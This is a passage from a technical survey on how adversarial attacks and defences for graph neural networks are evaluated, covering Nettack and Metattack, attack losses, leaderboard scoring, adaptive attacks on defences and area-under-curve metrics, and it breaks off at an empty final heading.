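The 40 targets are also a deliberately uneven sample. Suppose an attack flips 1 of the 10 high-margin nodes, 9 of the 10 low-margin nodes and 8 of the 20 random ones. The score is 18 out of 40, or 45%, but the best estimate for all correctly classified nodes is about 40%, because only the 20 random nodes are a representative sample of them. The selection rule also doesn't use degree, and Ngo and colleagues concluded that it under-represents high-degree nodes.

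### Retraining without an attack

Only nodes that the surrogate classified correctly could be targets, but GCNs trained on the unchanged Cora-ML graph still misclassified 10% of the targets. The no-attack row is in effect a zero-budget control, since it gives the score of an attacker who changes nothing. A study that counted every misclassified target as a success would give this attacker an ASR of 10%.

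Those errors occur because a GCN is a different model from the linear surrogate and because every training run starts from different random weights. The selection rule probably increases the effect of both, because a quarter of the targets are the ones that the surrogate came closest to misclassifying. If all the errors were among these low-margin targets, the GCN would misclassify 4 of the 10 in a typical split.

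Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, measured the second effect alone. They trained 50 GCNs on each of seven graphs and varied only the initial weights. If one run classified a CiteSeer node correctly, another run gave it a different class 3.6% of the time. This rate ranged from 0.8% to 5.1% across the seven graphs. Overall accuracy on CiteSeer had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, even though two runs disagreed on 7.3% of all nodes. Nodes at the edge of the graph tended to be the least stable. Such nodes usually have few links, so they are probably also among the easiest to attack.

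Fixing the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run, may not make results reproducible on another machine. GCNs with a fixed seed behaved deterministically in Klabunde and Lemmerich's tests. But *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) compares self-supervised GCNs trained with the same seeds on two machines with different software versions. On CiteSeer, accuracy differed by 0.89 points on average between a run and its rerun, compared with an expected 1.58 points between runs with unrelated seeds.

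Leaving out the clean-graph control can change a ranking. Suppose researchers test two models on 200 targets each:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when chosen | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong after retraining on the clean graph | 4 | 20 |
| Wrong after retraining on the attacked graphs | 40 | 48 |
| ASR without a control | 20% | 24% |
| Increase over the control | 18 points | 14 points |

The attack did more damage to X after accounting for the control, although Y looks more vulnerable without it. Dividing the increase by the share of targets that survived the control gives 18.4% for X and 15.6% for Y, so X is still the more affected of the two.

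The correction hardly matters for the direct attack, which left only 1% of the Cora-ML targets correctly classified, but it matters a great deal for weak attacks. When Nettack could change only the targets' neighbours on PolBlogs, the GCN misclassified 14% of targets, compared with 7% without an attack, so the attack accounted for only half of the errors. Zügner and colleagues handled this properly in their 2019 summary, which counts an attack as successful only if models misclassify the targets more often than after training on the original data.

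### How much 40 targets can tell

If an attack's true success rate is 30% and the targets are independent, the standard error with 40 targets is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{40}}\approx 0.072$$

or about 7 percentage points. A 95% interval around a measured 30% would run from roughly 16% to 44%. If only the 20 random targets count, because the aim is to estimate the rate for correctly classified nodes in general, the standard error rises to 10 points.

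Using five splits raises the number of targets to 200 and lowers the standard error to 3.2 points. The true standard error is probably a little higher, since all five splits use the same graph and some nodes may be targets more than once. Training ten models per target makes each target's result more reliable but does not increase the number of targets.

Comparisons between attacks are more precise if both attacks use the same targets, because the comparison then depends only on the nodes where their results differ. Suppose attack A flips 12 of 40 nodes and attack B flips 16. If B flips all of A's nodes and four more, the attacks differ on four nodes, and all four favour B. If the attacks were equally strong, all four would favour the same attack one time in eight. If B instead flips 10 nodes that A misses and A flips 6 that B misses, the totals are the same but the evidence for B is much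 weaker. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless the study publishes results for each node.

None of this undermines the main finding, since a fall from 90% to 1% is far too large to be chance. The comparison with the gradient attack is less certain. On Cora-ML, Nettack left 1% of targets correctly classified and the gradient attack left 3%, which is about 2 and 6 targets out of 200, and Ngo and colleagues point out that the original results were reported without standard deviations. The PolBlogs result is much better evidence that Nettack is stronger, since it left 6% of targets correctly classified and the gradient attack left 41%.

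### The same attack on 1,000 random nodes

Li, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network*, ran their Nettack evaluation quite differently. They drew 1,000 test nodes at random, whether or not a model had classified them correctly, and reported accuracy under attack. The budget was the target's degree, without the extra two changes. They attacked models that had already finished training, so retraining added no noise to the results. With 1,000 targets, the standard error at a rate of 30% is only about 1.4 percentage points.

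The SAT defence builds on an older one, SVD. Both replace the matrix of links with a simplified version that keeps only its strongest patterns (30 for Cora). This removes much of what Nettack adds, but it also discards real information. With SVD, a GCN's clean accuracy on Cora fell from 86.6% to 78.0%. SAT also perturbs the simplified matrix during training so that the model learns to tolerate small changes, and it kept clean accuracy at 85.2%.

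Under Nettack, the undefended GCN's accuracy on Cora was 5.3%. The two defences did far better, but which of them comes out ahead depends on the metric. In this table, the relative drops (RDA) follow from the published accuracies:

| Graph | SVD: clean | SVD: attacked | SVD: RDA | SAT: clean | SAT: attacked | SAT: RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 78.0% | 67.1% | 14.0% | 85.2% | 69.5% | 18.4% |
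| Cora-ML | 77.1% | 68.3% | 11.4% | 86.1% | 70.3% | 18.4% |
| CiteSeer | 68.6% | 64.7% | 5.7% | 72.4% | 67.1% | 7.3% |
| PubMed | 80.4% | 77.5% | 3.6% | 85.8% | 82.0% | 4.4% |

On all four graphs, SAT has the higher adversarial accuracy but SVD has the smaller relative drop. The drops are approximate because the clean figures come from the whole test set and the attacked figures from the sample of 1,000. The difference in ranking between the two measures looks reliable on Cora and Cora-ML. On CiteSeer and PubMed, the absolute drops of the two defences differ by only 1.4 and 0.9 points, which could easily be chance.

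SVD would probably have the lower ASR on Cora as well. By the identity in the previous section, it does unless the attack corrected more than about 41% of the nodes that each model misclassified at the start. That seems unlikely, but the number of corrections depends on whether Nettack's class $c_0$ is the true class or the class that the model predicted, a choice that didn't matter when all 40 targets were correctly classified. If a node is already misclassified and the attacker uses the predicted class, the attack pushes the model away from its mistake and may well correct it.

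The rule of 40 targets would not have made the comparison fair. If researchers chose random targets that a plain GCN classifies correctly, SVD would misclassify at least 9.9% of them without any attack, because its clean accuracy is 8.6 points lower. If they chose targets separately for each defence, they would again be scoring the defences on different sets of nodes.

Another test by Li and colleagues suggests that SAT's lead under Nettack comes mostly from higher clean accuracy. Without adversarial training, their model scored 78.3% on the clean Cora graph and 66.5% under Nettack, close to SVD on both. Adversarial training added 3 points under attack and more than twice that on the clean graph.

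Under a different attack, PGD, both metrics rank SAT above SVD. PGD, which follows gradients as if edges could be fractional, cut accuracy on Cora to 55.4% for SVD, a relative drop of 29.0%, and to 69.6% for SAT, a relative drop of 18.3%. SAT also leads on both metrics on the other three graphs, though the relative drops on PubMed are almost equal. SVD's small losses under Nettack are therefore due more to the kind of edges Nettack adds than to SVD's general robustness.

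## Whole-graph attacks: accuracy tables, attack losses and leaderboards

A global attack aims at the whole test set, so researchers can measure it without choosing targets. That avoids the sampling problems of Nettack's 40 targets, but the score again includes nodes that the model misclassified before the attack, and the attacker can waste budget on them.

### How Metattack poisons a graph

Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, introduced the global attack that most later studies use, called Metattack. It is a poisoning attack. Instead of retraining a model for every possible change, it treats the graph as a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that someone fixes before training, and differentiates through the training process:

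1. Train a surrogate GCN on the current graph.
2. Compute the meta-gradient, which is how much the attacker's objective after training would change if each entry in the matrix of links changed slightly.
3. Score every pair of nodes. *DeepInsight* (2021) gives the score as the meta-gradient times $(1-2a_{uv})$, where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the nodes have a link and 0 if not. The factor reverses the sign for existing links, because deleting a link lowers its entry.
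4. Add or delete the link with the highest score, and repeat until the budget runs out.

The attacker doesn't know the labels of the test nodes, so the variant called Meta-Self uses the surrogate's predictions instead. Jin and colleagues describe it as the most destructive variant. They used it on Cora, CiteSeer and PolBlogs, and used an approximation that needs fewer computing resources on PubMed.

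### Accuracy at each perturbation rate

Jin and colleagues poisoned each graph with Metattack at rates from 0% to 25% of its edges, in steps of five points. They then trained every model on the same poisoned graphs and reported the average test accuracy over ten runs. Many later papers on defences have used a similar table. These are some of the results for Cora, in per cent:

| Edges changed | GCN | GAT | SVD | Jaccard-GCN | Pro-GNN |
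|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.50 | 83.97 | 80.63 | 82.05 | 82.98 |
| 5% | 76.55 | 80.44 | 78.39 | 79.13 | 82.27 |
| 10% | 70.39 | 75.61 | 71.47 | 75.16 | 79.03 |
| 15% | 65.10 | 69.78 | 66.69 | 71.03 | 76.40 |
| 20% | 59.56 | 59.94 | 58.94 | 65.71 | 73.32 |
| 25% | 47.53 | 54.78 | 52.06 | 60.82 | 69.72 |

GAT, the graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Pro-GNN is the defence that Jin and colleagues proposed. It learns a cleaned matrix of links $S$ together with the GCN's weights, by minimizing

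$$\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^\top\hat{L}X)+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{GNN}$$

The first term keeps $S$ close to the poisoned matrix $A$. The next two favour a matrix with few links and a simple overall pattern. The fourth penalizes links between nodes with dissimilar features, where $\hat{L}$ is a normalized matrix computed from $S$. The last term is the GCN's ordinary training loss.

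The table leaves the choice of metric to the reader, because each column contains both clean and adversarial accuracy. Pro-GNN is ahead of the other models in the last row on any metric. Some other comparisons depend on the choice:

| At 25% of edges changed | GAT, Cora | SVD, Cora | Jaccard-GCN, PubMed | SVD, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 83.97% | 80.63% | 87.06% | 83.44% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 54.78% | 52.06% | 83.66% | 82.72% |
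| Absolute drop | 29.19 points | 28.57 points | 3.40 points | 0.72 points |
| RDA | 34.8% | 35.4% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

On Cora, SVD has a slightly smaller absolute drop than GAT, but GAT does better on RDA and adversarial accuracy. The drops differ by only 0.6 points, which could easily be due to chance. The reversal on PubMed is much less likely to be due to chance, since no standard deviation there is above 0.21 points. There, SVD lost far less accuracy than Jaccard-GCN by either measure, yet Jaccard-GCN classified about 150 more test papers correctly.

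Both defences did worse on PubMed than a model that Jin and colleagues trained on the features alone, which scored 84.14% on PubMed and 62.12% on Cora. Because it ignores the links, its RDA is zero at any budget. On Cora, every other model they tested except Pro-GNN fell below that baseline at 25%, and the plain GCN fell below it between 15% and 20%. Every such table should include the features-only model, because a defence that can't beat it gets no net benefit from the graph.

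The columns can also show that an attack is not the strongest possible. On CiteSeer, GAT's accuracy was 61.04% with 20% of edges changed and 61.85% with 25%. Worst-case accuracy can't rise with the budget, since an attacker allowed to change more edges can always change fewer. The rise is small enough to be noise, but Metattack also computed the changes on a surrogate GCN, so they weren't necessarily the worst ones for GAT.

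### The same table in 2026

Xue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge*, still report clean accuracy next to accuracy under Metattack, with attack budgets of 25% and 50% of edges. They also ran two other global attacks. Their defence, ProGAP, trains a detector on one large graph to tell original edges from edges an attack added. On a new graph, ProGAP deletes the edges that the detector flags as suspicious. To adapt the detector, ProGAP learns two short lists of numbers, called prompts, and adds them to the features of nodes that seem vulnerable, such as those with few neighbours.

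These are some of their results on CiteSeer, with Metattack changing 25% of the edges:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Absolute drop | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 73.20% | 57.52% | 15.68 points | 21.4% |
| GADC | 72.75% | 68.89% | 3.86 points | 5.3% |
| HANG-quad | 63.17% | 63.72% | −0.55 points | −0.9% |
| ProGAP, trained on PubMed | 73.15% | 70.92% | 2.23 points | 3.0% |

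HANG-quad, an earlier defence, scores best on both measures of loss because its accuracy rose slightly under attack. But its accuracy was 10 points below ProGAP's before the attack and 7.2 points below under attack. It was also very close to the 63.75% that Jin and colleagues measured on CiteSeer for the features-only model. The two studies may have prepared the data differently, but the similarity suggests that HANG-quad gained little from the links even before the attack.

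Xue and colleagues state that ProGAP was best in 22 of 28 adversarial settings, but four of the 28 rows in their table have no attack. One of ProGAP's three versions, which differ in the graph used to train the detector, led in 22 of the 24 attacked settings. The mislabelled total therefore makes the result look weaker than it was, though each competing defence had only one version.

One entry is probably a copying error. The version trained on a graph of computer products is listed as scoring 73.97% on CiteSeer with 50% of edges changed, which is higher than its 73.15% on the clean graph. The same mean and standard deviation appear for that version on Cora under a different attack.

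Comparing figures between papers is risky even when the dataset, attack and defence are the same. On Cora with 25% of edges changed by Metattack, the SVD defence reached 52.06% accuracy in tests by Jin and colleagues and 63.86% in tests by Xue and colleagues. The gap of almost 12 points is larger than many of the differences between defences within either paper. Different data splits, settings or poisoned graphs could have contributed.

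### Where the attacker's budget goes

Metattack and many other global attacks try to maximize average cross-entropy, the loss that models usually minimize in training. For one node it is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class. This loss is a poor guide to accuracy. Lowering $p$ from 0.05 to 0.001 for a node that the model already misclassifies raises that node's cross-entropy by 3.9 but leaves accuracy the same. In a problem with two classes, lowering $p$ from 0.55 to 0.45 makes the model get one more node wrong but raises that node's cross-entropy by only 0.2, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy will prefer the first change.

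In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues found that this happens in practice. When they attacked a one-layer GCN on PubMed with a budget of 1% of edges, the attack with cross-entropy loss used much of the budget on nodes that were already misclassified. In some of their tests, the loss kept rising while accuracy recovered almost to its clean level.

They argue that a good loss for a global attack should ignore nodes that are already misclassified and favour nodes that are only just classified correctly. The next table gives the reward under four losses for slightly lowering a node's margin, assuming two classes and measuring the margin in the model's scores before softmax.

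| Margin | Cross-entropy | Carlini–Wagner | Masked cross-entropy | Tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (clearly wrong) | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 (barely right) | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.96 |
| 3 (clearly right) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The Carlini–Wagner loss, which comes from work on images, stops changing once a node is misclassified. But a given reduction in margin counts equally for every correctly classified node, so an attack may use its whole budget on confidently classified nodes without changing any of their predictions. Masked cross-entropy is cross-entropy averaged only over correctly classified nodes. The tanh margin loss is $\tanh(\max_{c\neq y}z_c-z_y)$, where $z_c$ is the score of class $c$ and $y$ is the true class. It is steepest where the margin is zero and flattens on both sides.

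Geisler and colleagues prove that attacking the smallest positive margins first is optimal if attacks on different nodes don't interfere with each other and nodes with larger margins take more edges to flip. Suppose four nodes take 1, 2, 3 and 5 edges to flip and the budget is 6 edges. Starting with the smallest margin flips three nodes, while starting with the largest flips at most two. In general, replacing a node in any attack plan with an omitted node that takes fewer edges never reduces the number of flips. The two assumptions are crude for a small graph, where one new edge can affect many nodes, but more reasonable when the graph is large and the budget small.

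The choice of loss made a large difference on Cora-ML. With 10% of edges changed, a GCN with a clean accuracy of 82.7% fell to these levels:

| Loss | Greedy attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

Masking increased the absolute drop from 9.1 to 18.6 points for the greedy attack, which changes one edge at a time. It didn't help PGD, which gives each possible change a fractional weight and keeps the total within the budget. Once a node is misclassified, masked cross-entropy provides no gradient to maintain the weights that flipped it. PGD still shrinks all the weights to stay within the budget, so the node is eventually classified correctly again and the process repeats. The tanh margin avoids this by keeping a small gradient after the node has flipped.

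Clean accuracy can therefore distort a comparison before anyone computes a metric. If researchers attack each model directly with a cross-entropy loss, the attack can spend more of its budget on nodes that a less accurate model already misclassifies, so that model may look more robust.

A better attack loss can also widen a defence's lead over a plain GCN without the defence being any more robust. Geisler and colleagues propose a defence called Soft Median, which gives little weight to neighbours far from the median of the neighbourhood. They computed their PGD attack on a plain GCN and transferred it to the defence. With cross-entropy, the defence scored 74.5% and the GCN 72.0%; with the tanh margin, they scored 75.8% and 66.2%. The defence's lead grew from 2.5 to 9.6 points because the new loss made the attack stronger only against the GCN. An attack computed directly on the defence lowered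 its score to 69.0%.

### Attacks on larger graphs

PGD stores a weight for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the graph's size. On ogbn-arxiv it would need about 1 terabyte. Geisler and colleagues developed a version called PR-BCD (projected randomized block coordinate descent) that needs about 4 gigabytes. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random block of possible edge changes, 10 million of them for ogbn-arxiv.
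2. Adjust their weights by following the gradient of the tanh margin loss, and scale the weights back to fit the budget.
3. Discard changes whose weight is zero, or the lower half if most are above zero, and draw new ones to replace them.
4. After 400 rounds, stop replacing changes and fine-tune the weights for another 100.
5. Turn the weights into actual edge changes within the budget.

The attack examines only a small fraction of all pairs at a time, but the most promising changes survive from round to round. On the small graphs it was about as strong as PGD. With 10% of edges changed, it had these effects on a GCN:

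| Graph | Nodes | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 82.7% | 64.5% | 22% |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 78.1% | 62.0% | 21% |
| ogbn-arxiv | 169,343 | 70.6% | 23.5% | 67% |
| ogbn-products | 2,449,029 | 75.1% | 46.5% | 38% |

Geisler and colleagues compare Cora-ML (which they call Cora here) with the two largest graphs and suggest that larger graphs are more fragile. They caution that the comparison ignores other differences between the datasets, such as ogbn-arxiv's smaller test set and continuous features, and leave a rigorous study to future work. The caution is well justified, because the drop does not always grow with graph size. It is slightly smaller on PubMed than on Cora-ML, although PubMed has seven times as many nodes, and much smaller on ogbn-products than on ogbn-arxiv, although ogbn-products is 14 times the size.

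The budgets also weren't equal. A 10% budget is a share of all edges, but only the test nodes affect the score. It allows about 117,000 changes for roughly 49,000 test papers on ogbn-arxiv (2.4 per paper), but only about 800 changes for some 2,500 test papers on Cora-ML (0.3 per paper). This must explain part of the difference between 22% and 67%. RDA corrects for clean accuracy, but not for differences in budget between graphs. The number of classes probably matters too, because accuracy can fall further with 40 classes than with seven.

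In the same tests, changing roughly 2% of the edges in ogbn-products reduced the GCN's accuracy to below 60%, about what a network that ignores the links achieves.

### A leaderboard with injected nodes

Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021) designed *Graph Robustness Benchmark* to make comparisons fair by setting the same rules for everyone. It has public leaderboards and five graphs, which range from 2,680 to 659,574 nodes. The benchmark includes attacks that change existing edges, but its main example uses injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes with a limited number of links. Zheng and colleagues consider injection more realistic than modification because an attacker can usually create a new account or document more easily than alter someone else's. Their sample code for Cora allows up to 20 new nodes with up to 20 links each.

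All attacks are evasion attacks, and models train without seeing the test nodes. The second rule corrects a flaw in an earlier competition, where defenders could have memorized the genuine nodes and then recognized the injected ones. The attacker sees the graph and the training labels but doesn't know which model or defence is in use, so most of the attacks are transfer attacks.

The benchmark also splits test nodes by degree. Zheng and colleagues remove the 5% of nodes with the fewest links and the 5% with the most, then divide the rest into three equal groups by degree and draw test nodes from each. They call the groups easy, medium and hard to attack, with the easy nodes having the fewest links. TDGIA, the strongest injection attack, lowered the average accuracy of ten models on the largest graph, grb-aminer, by 6.7 points for easy nodes and 0.5 points for hard ones. A plain GAT fell the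 most on easy nodes, from 59.88% to 42.40%, but only from 75.76% to 75.03% on hard ones. The gap between its accuracy on the two groups was 15.9 points before the attack and 32.6 points after it. Nodes with few links are harder to classify even without an attack, so adversarial accuracy alone overstates how much more damage the attack does to them.

### Average, worst three and weighted scores

Each defence gets three scores. One is its average accuracy across the attacks, and another is its average over the three attacks that hurt it most. For the third, the weighted score, Zheng and colleagues sort the accuracies from lowest to highest, $s_1\le s_2\le\dots\le s_n$, and compute

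$$s_w=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_is_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{1/i^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}1/j^2}$$

They score attacks in the same way but sort from highest to lowest, so the most effective defences get the most weight. The middle score is the average over the three best defences.

The scores can conflict, as they do for two models on grb-aminer. One is R-GCN, which represents each node as a probability distribution to absorb the effect of an attack. The other is a GAT with layer normalization, which rescales each node's numbers to a common range. The weighted scores here are calculated from the published accuracies on all test nodes.

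| | R-GCN | GAT with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.85% | 68.47% |
| TDGIA | 61.99% | 59.69% |
| SPEIT | 64.06% | 64.02% |
| Random injection | 64.45% | 67.54% |
| PGD | 65.05% | 66.49% |
| FGSM | 65.05% | 66.50% |
| Average | 64.41% | 65.45% |
| Average of lowest three | 63.50% | 63.39% |
| Weighted score | 62.80% | 61.58% |

With six entries, the weights are about 67.1%, 16.8%, 7.5%, 4.2%, 2.7% and 1.9%. For R-GCN this gives

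$$0.671(61.99)+0.168(64.06)+0.075(64.45)+0.042(65.05)+0.027(65.05)+0.019(65.85)\approx 62.8$$

The GAT has the higher average, but R-GCN has the higher weighted score because two thirds of the weight falls on TDGIA. The leaderboard ranks by the weighted score, which is sensible for security because an attacker who can choose a method will choose one that works.

The published averages have six entries because they include the row without an attack as well as the five attacks. Over the five attacks alone, R-GCN would average 64.12%. Clean accuracy therefore makes up a sixth of the average but usually only about 2% of the weighted score, because it tends to come last in the sorted list. It would be clearer to report it separately, as the table does, and leave it out of the robustness scores.

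Clean accuracy has a much larger effect through the other entries, because every score measures accuracy under attack rather than accuracy lost. Even so, the ranking differs greatly from one based on clean accuracy. R-GCN with adversarial training, which also learned from attacked graphs, came second of the ten listed models but only eighth on clean accuracy. The plain GAT came tenth but had the second-highest clean accuracy. Some of the lower places are uncertain, since the weighted scores of the eighth and ninth models differ by about 0.7 points and the ninth model's score had a standard deviation of 3.38 points over ten repetitions of the attacks.

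### What a fixed set of attacks leaves out

The average also depends on which attacks are in the set. PGD and FGSM gave almost identical results against all ten models, so the average in effect counts one fairly weak attack twice. Adding more weak attacks would pull every average towards clean accuracy. The weighted score is much less sensitive to added weak attacks, but more sensitive to a new strong one. If a new attack cut R-GCN's accuracy to 50% and did little to the other nine models, R-GCN's weighted score would fall from 62.8 to 54.5, and it would drop from fourth place to last.

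Zheng and colleagues expect the rankings to change as people submit better methods. They also accept that a defence can't rely on staying secret, a rule known in cryptography as Kerckhoffs's principle. They therefore test each defence against many attacks, so that a high score reflects general strength instead of success against one attack. But none of those attacks uses knowledge of the particular defence, so an adaptive attack could still reverse the rankings.

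## Adaptive attacks and the area under the robustness curve

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested seven defences, designing a separate set of adaptive attacks for each. They also proposed summarizing the results over a range of budgets in one number, so that a comparison doesn't depend on the choice of a single budget. Clean accuracy affects that number too, though less visibly than it affects ASR or RDA.

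### Seven defences and 120 targets

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by how they work. Before running any experiments, they chose seven to represent the main categories, usually taking the most cited. Six have come up already: Jaccard-GCN, SVD, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, R-GCN and Soft Median. The seventh, GRAND, trains on many copies of the data, each with the features of some randomly chosen nodes removed, and penalizes inconsistent predictions across the copies. The researchers left out adversarial training, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would take a great deal of computation.

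The tests used CiteSeer and a graph labeled Cora ML. With 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, this graph is the connected part of Cora, not the larger Cora-ML graph on which Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack. The tests used five random splits, and global attacks could change up to 15% of all edges.

The local attacks targeted 120 nodes per split, with 20 from each of six groups defined by degree (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 to 10, and 15 to 25). Budgets went up to 200% of the target's degree. At a 70% budget, for example, the attacker could change seven edges for a node of degree ten. Using 120 targets instead of Nettack's 40 lowers the standard error of a 30% rate from 7.2 to 4.2 percentage points. High-degree nodes are over-represented, since a third of the targets have a degree of at least eight and the average node has a degree of about four. This matters less than it would with a fixed budget, because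 the number of changes needed to flip a node's prediction was usually proportional to its degree.

The 120 target nodes apparently didn't have to be classified correctly before the attack. The local score is adversarial accuracy, the share of these nodes that the model classifies correctly after the attack, so mistakes on the clean graph also count against the defence.

### How to get past a defence

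An attacker can easily get around filters like the one in Jaccard-GCN by searching only among edges that pass them. Mujkanovic and colleagues took about half an hour to develop an initial working attack on that defence.

SVD took them about three days. Its simplified version of the matrix of links $A$ is called a low-rank approximation, written $\mathrm{LRA}(A)$. An attacker who ignores the simplification wastes budget on edges that it removes, and gradients computed through it are too unstable to be much use. The solution was to approximate the effect of the attacker's changes $\delta A$ as

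$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\approx \mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W$$

The symbol $\circ$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and each entry of $W$ estimates how much of a change to the corresponding link would survive the simplification. The strongest patterns in the graph mostly involve a few nodes, so changes to their links tend to survive. In practice, adding links to high-degree nodes worked particularly well. The attacker uses the approximation only to choose the edges, and the final test uses the complete defence.

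Attacking Pro-GNN took more trial and error. Perturbations found with PGD worked only if the victim model was trained with the same random seed as the model used to find them. Mujkanovic and colleagues avoided this dependence by training several models with different seeds and using a random one at each step. They also started some attacks from a perturbation that had already worked well against a plain GCN.

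Against many of the defences, the adaptive attacks also used the tanh margin or a similar loss instead of cross-entropy. For poisoning, Meta-PGD combined PGD with the meta-gradients of Metattack. It can reverse an early choice of edge, whereas Metattack keeps every edge it picks. For local attacks, the most effective method was usually a greedy search that tried each single-edge change near the target and kept the best.

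The resulting attacks differ between defences. In the local tests, 2.3% of the changes against the GCN were deletions, compared with 13.9% against GNNGuard and 17.3% against Soft Median. An attack copied from the GCN would therefore make few of the deletions that work against those two defences.

### Tuning the defences and the baseline

Many of the defences did badly with the settings their inventors had recommended. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore looked for settings that improved robustness to adaptive attacks while keeping clean accuracy constant. Keeping it constant avoids the usual disagreement between metrics. If two versions of a defence both score 83% on the clean graph, but one scores 74% under attack and the other 71%, the first is better on adversarial accuracy, absolute drop and RDA.

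They tuned the GCN in the same way. This matters because most of the defences are modified GCNs, and a tuned defence could beat an untuned GCN only because of its settings. The tuned GCN had 64 hidden units instead of 16 and randomly switched off 90% of them at each training step instead of 50%. Clean accuracy still differs across defences after tuning, so comparisons still depend on the metric.

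### The envelope curve

No single attack is strongest at every budget. Mujkanovic and colleagues ran several attacks on each model and kept the lowest accuracy at each budget, which gives an envelope curve. They also counted every result from a smaller budget as an attempt at the larger one. Suppose three attacks give these accuracies:

| Edges changed | PGD | Metattack | Meta-PGD | Envelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
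| 0% | 83% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 2% | 79% | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| 4% | 76% | 73% | 72% | 72% |
| 6% | 74% | 73% | 73% | 72% |

The lowest result at 6% is 73%, but the envelope stays at 72% because the attacker could reuse the 4% perturbation. The same rule would remove the small rise in GAT's accuracy on CiteSeer in Jin and colleagues' tests.

The envelope is still an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and adding attacks can lower it but never raise it. An envelope from three attacks is therefore hard to compare with one from thirty. Mujkanovic and colleagues partly dealt with this by also testing each defence on the strongest perturbations they had found for the other defences.

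### The area above the perceptron

The area under the curve (AUC) is the average height of the envelope over a range of budgets. It works well for local attacks, which flipped the predictions for nearly every target before the budget reached 200% of the target's degree. Global attacks keep lowering accuracy at budgets far above realistic levels, so the AUC would depend on the maximum budget the researcher chose.

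Mujkanovic and colleagues stop where a multilayer perceptron, a neural network that uses only the features and ignores the links, would do better. Beyond that budget, the user could simply throw the attacked graph away. The relative AUC, or RAUC, is the area between the envelope $c(b)$ and the perceptron's accuracy $a_{\mathrm{MLP}}$:

$$\mathrm{RAUC}(c)=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\big)\,db$$

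Here $b$ is the budget and $b_0$ is the budget at which the envelope crosses the perceptron's line. They then rescale the area so that 0% corresponds to the perceptron and 100% to perfect accuracy.

The rescaling needs a range of budgets, because a perfect model's accuracy never falls to the MLP's. The natural choice is the largest budget tested, 15%, for every model. If we instead divided by each model's own $b_0$ and accuracy fell in a straight line, the score would be half of $(A-a_{\mathrm{MLP}})/(1-a_{\mathrm{MLP}})$, where $A$ is clean accuracy, and wouldn't depend on the attack.

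The local AUC has no such baseline, and a model that ignores the links can score highest. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, tested models with adaptive local attacks on a graph that they also call Cora ML. Over budgets up to 200% of degree, their published accuracies give an AUC of 12.3% for a GCN and 71.8% for their own defence, RUNG, which cuts links between nodes with very different representations. The perceptron, which ignores the links, has a constant accuracy of 72.6% and therefore a slightly higher AUC than RUNG, although its RAUC in a global test would be zero by definition.

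### Two straight-line models

Suppose the perceptron's accuracy is 60%. Model 1's accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% on the clean graph to 60% at a budget of 10%, and model 2's falls in a straight line from 76% to 60% at a budget of 12%. The area between each model's curve and the perceptron's line is a triangle.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 76% |
| Adversarial accuracy at 5% | 70% | 69.3% |
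| RDA at 5% | 12.5% | 8.8% |
| Budget at which the perceptron catches up | 10% | 12% |
| RAUC before rescaling | ½ × 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.0100 | ½ × 0.16 × 0.12 = 0.0096 |
| RAUC rescaled over budgets up to 15% | 16.7% | 16.0% |

Model 2 loses accuracy more slowly and stays above the perceptron up to a larger budget, but it has the lower RAUC because model 1 starts four points higher. Budgets below 6%, where model 1 is more accurate, also contribute more to the RAUC because both curves are furthest above the perceptron there. The area under each curve and above the perceptron is a triangle, with three quarters of its area in the first half of the budget range.

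If accuracy falls at a constant rate $s$, the area before rescaling is

$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\frac{(A-a_{\mathrm{MLP}})^2}{2s}$$

Halving the rate at which a model loses accuracy under attack doubles its RAUC, but doubling the gap between its clean accuracy and the perceptron's accuracy quadruples it. RAUC therefore combines the benefit a model gets from the graph with the speed at which an attack removes that benefit. This combination is sensible for deciding whether to use the graph at all, but it is less suitable for measuring damage, because a model can improve its score without becoming any harder to attack.

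The ranking can also depend on the perceptron. If its accuracy were 58% instead of 60%, model 2 would score slightly higher, with 0.01215 against 0.0121. So two researchers who tuned the perceptron differently could rank the same two envelopes in opposite orders. RAUCs from different graphs are hard to compare for the same reason. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the GCN's clean accuracy exceeded a features-only model's by 21.4 points on Cora but only 8.3 on CiteSeer. If both GCNs lost accuracy at the same rate, the RAUC on CiteSeer would be about 15% of the one on Cora.

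### What the adaptive attacks found

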